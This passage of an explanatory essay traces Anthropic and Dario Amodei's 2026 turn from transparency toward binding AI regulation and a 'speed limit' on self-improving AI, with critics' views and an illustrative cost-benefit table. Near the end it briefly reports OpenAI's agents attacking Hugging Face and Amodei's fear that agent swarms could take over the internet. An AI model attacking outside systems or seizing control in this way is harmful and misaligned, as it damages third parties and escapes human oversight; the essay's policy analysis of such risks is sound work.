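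Testing a model may achieve little if the tester can't block its release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a framework in which a federal agency had to evaluate every frontier model but couldn't stop a release, and the developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. How well such a rule works depends on the agency's staffing. The institute added that with roughly five frontier companies, government testers might be faster than a private industry built from scratch.

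In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for slower progress. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the whole frontier. The law would let the government block risky training as well as risky releases.

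Amodei had also changed his mind about liability, which Anthropic's 2024 proposal had mostly relied on. He now thought liability was not enough and wanted "regulation *in addition to* existing product liability rules" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He also wrote that companies should be held responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, which was SB 1047's standard. Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, strongly agreed with him about liability but still considered Anthropic's own idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

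Others suspected a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead benefits if everyone has to slow down together. But Karpf also noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably to the September essay, though a slowdown would keep their companies behind. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

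### A new view of the danger, or the old plan?

Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had followed a plan in which transparency would come first and supply the evidence, and binding rules would follow once the risks were better understood. In 2024, he said, the company already knew that AI might one day help make weapons that could kill millions, but not how the danger would appear or how to test for it. He repeated the company's old worry that an early law would require the wrong things, and said that even in its own safety policy, requirements that hardly matter can take up "95%" of the compliance work. These doubts had given him "mixed feelings" about SB 1047.

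The record from 2024 mostly supports him. Anthropic's July letter had said that enforcement before any harm occurs might suit a mature industry with settled methods, so it hadn't permanently ruled out stricter rules. In August 2024 the company told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. Amodei asked for binding rules just under 22 months later, within that period. Anthropic could make the June proposal without raising its estimate of the risk, as long as it saw its earlier forecast starting to come true. Amodei thought this had happened when Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, showed how dangerous AI could be in cybersecurity.

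Nobody has clearly met the plan's second condition, though. Anthropic had wanted settled testing methods, but Bommasani and colleagues still described AI testing as "nascent and ad hoc" in 2025. The reasons Amodei gave in 2026 were mainly about how close the danger was, not how good the tests had become. The formula from the section on risk shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a testing law costs $50 million and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion.

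| | Chance of catastrophe | Share the law averts | Expected benefit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5% | 5% | $25 million | Oppose |
| The danger grows | 2% | 5% | $100 million | Support |
| The tests improve | 0.5% | 20% | $100 million | Support |

An outsider who sees only the change from "oppose" to "support" can't tell which number moved.

Amodei's call to slow down is different, because he said explicitly that he had changed his mind. He wrote in September 2026 that pausing or slowing AI had "made little sense" in 2023, when studying the models of the time to learn about alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now supported slowing down because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be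 able to take over the whole internet. Anthropic's 2024 letters had not asked for anything like a limit on the pace of AI development, and the company's worries about prescriptive rules would normally be a reason to oppose one. In this case, greater fear of the technology does seem to have changed what kind of law he would accept.
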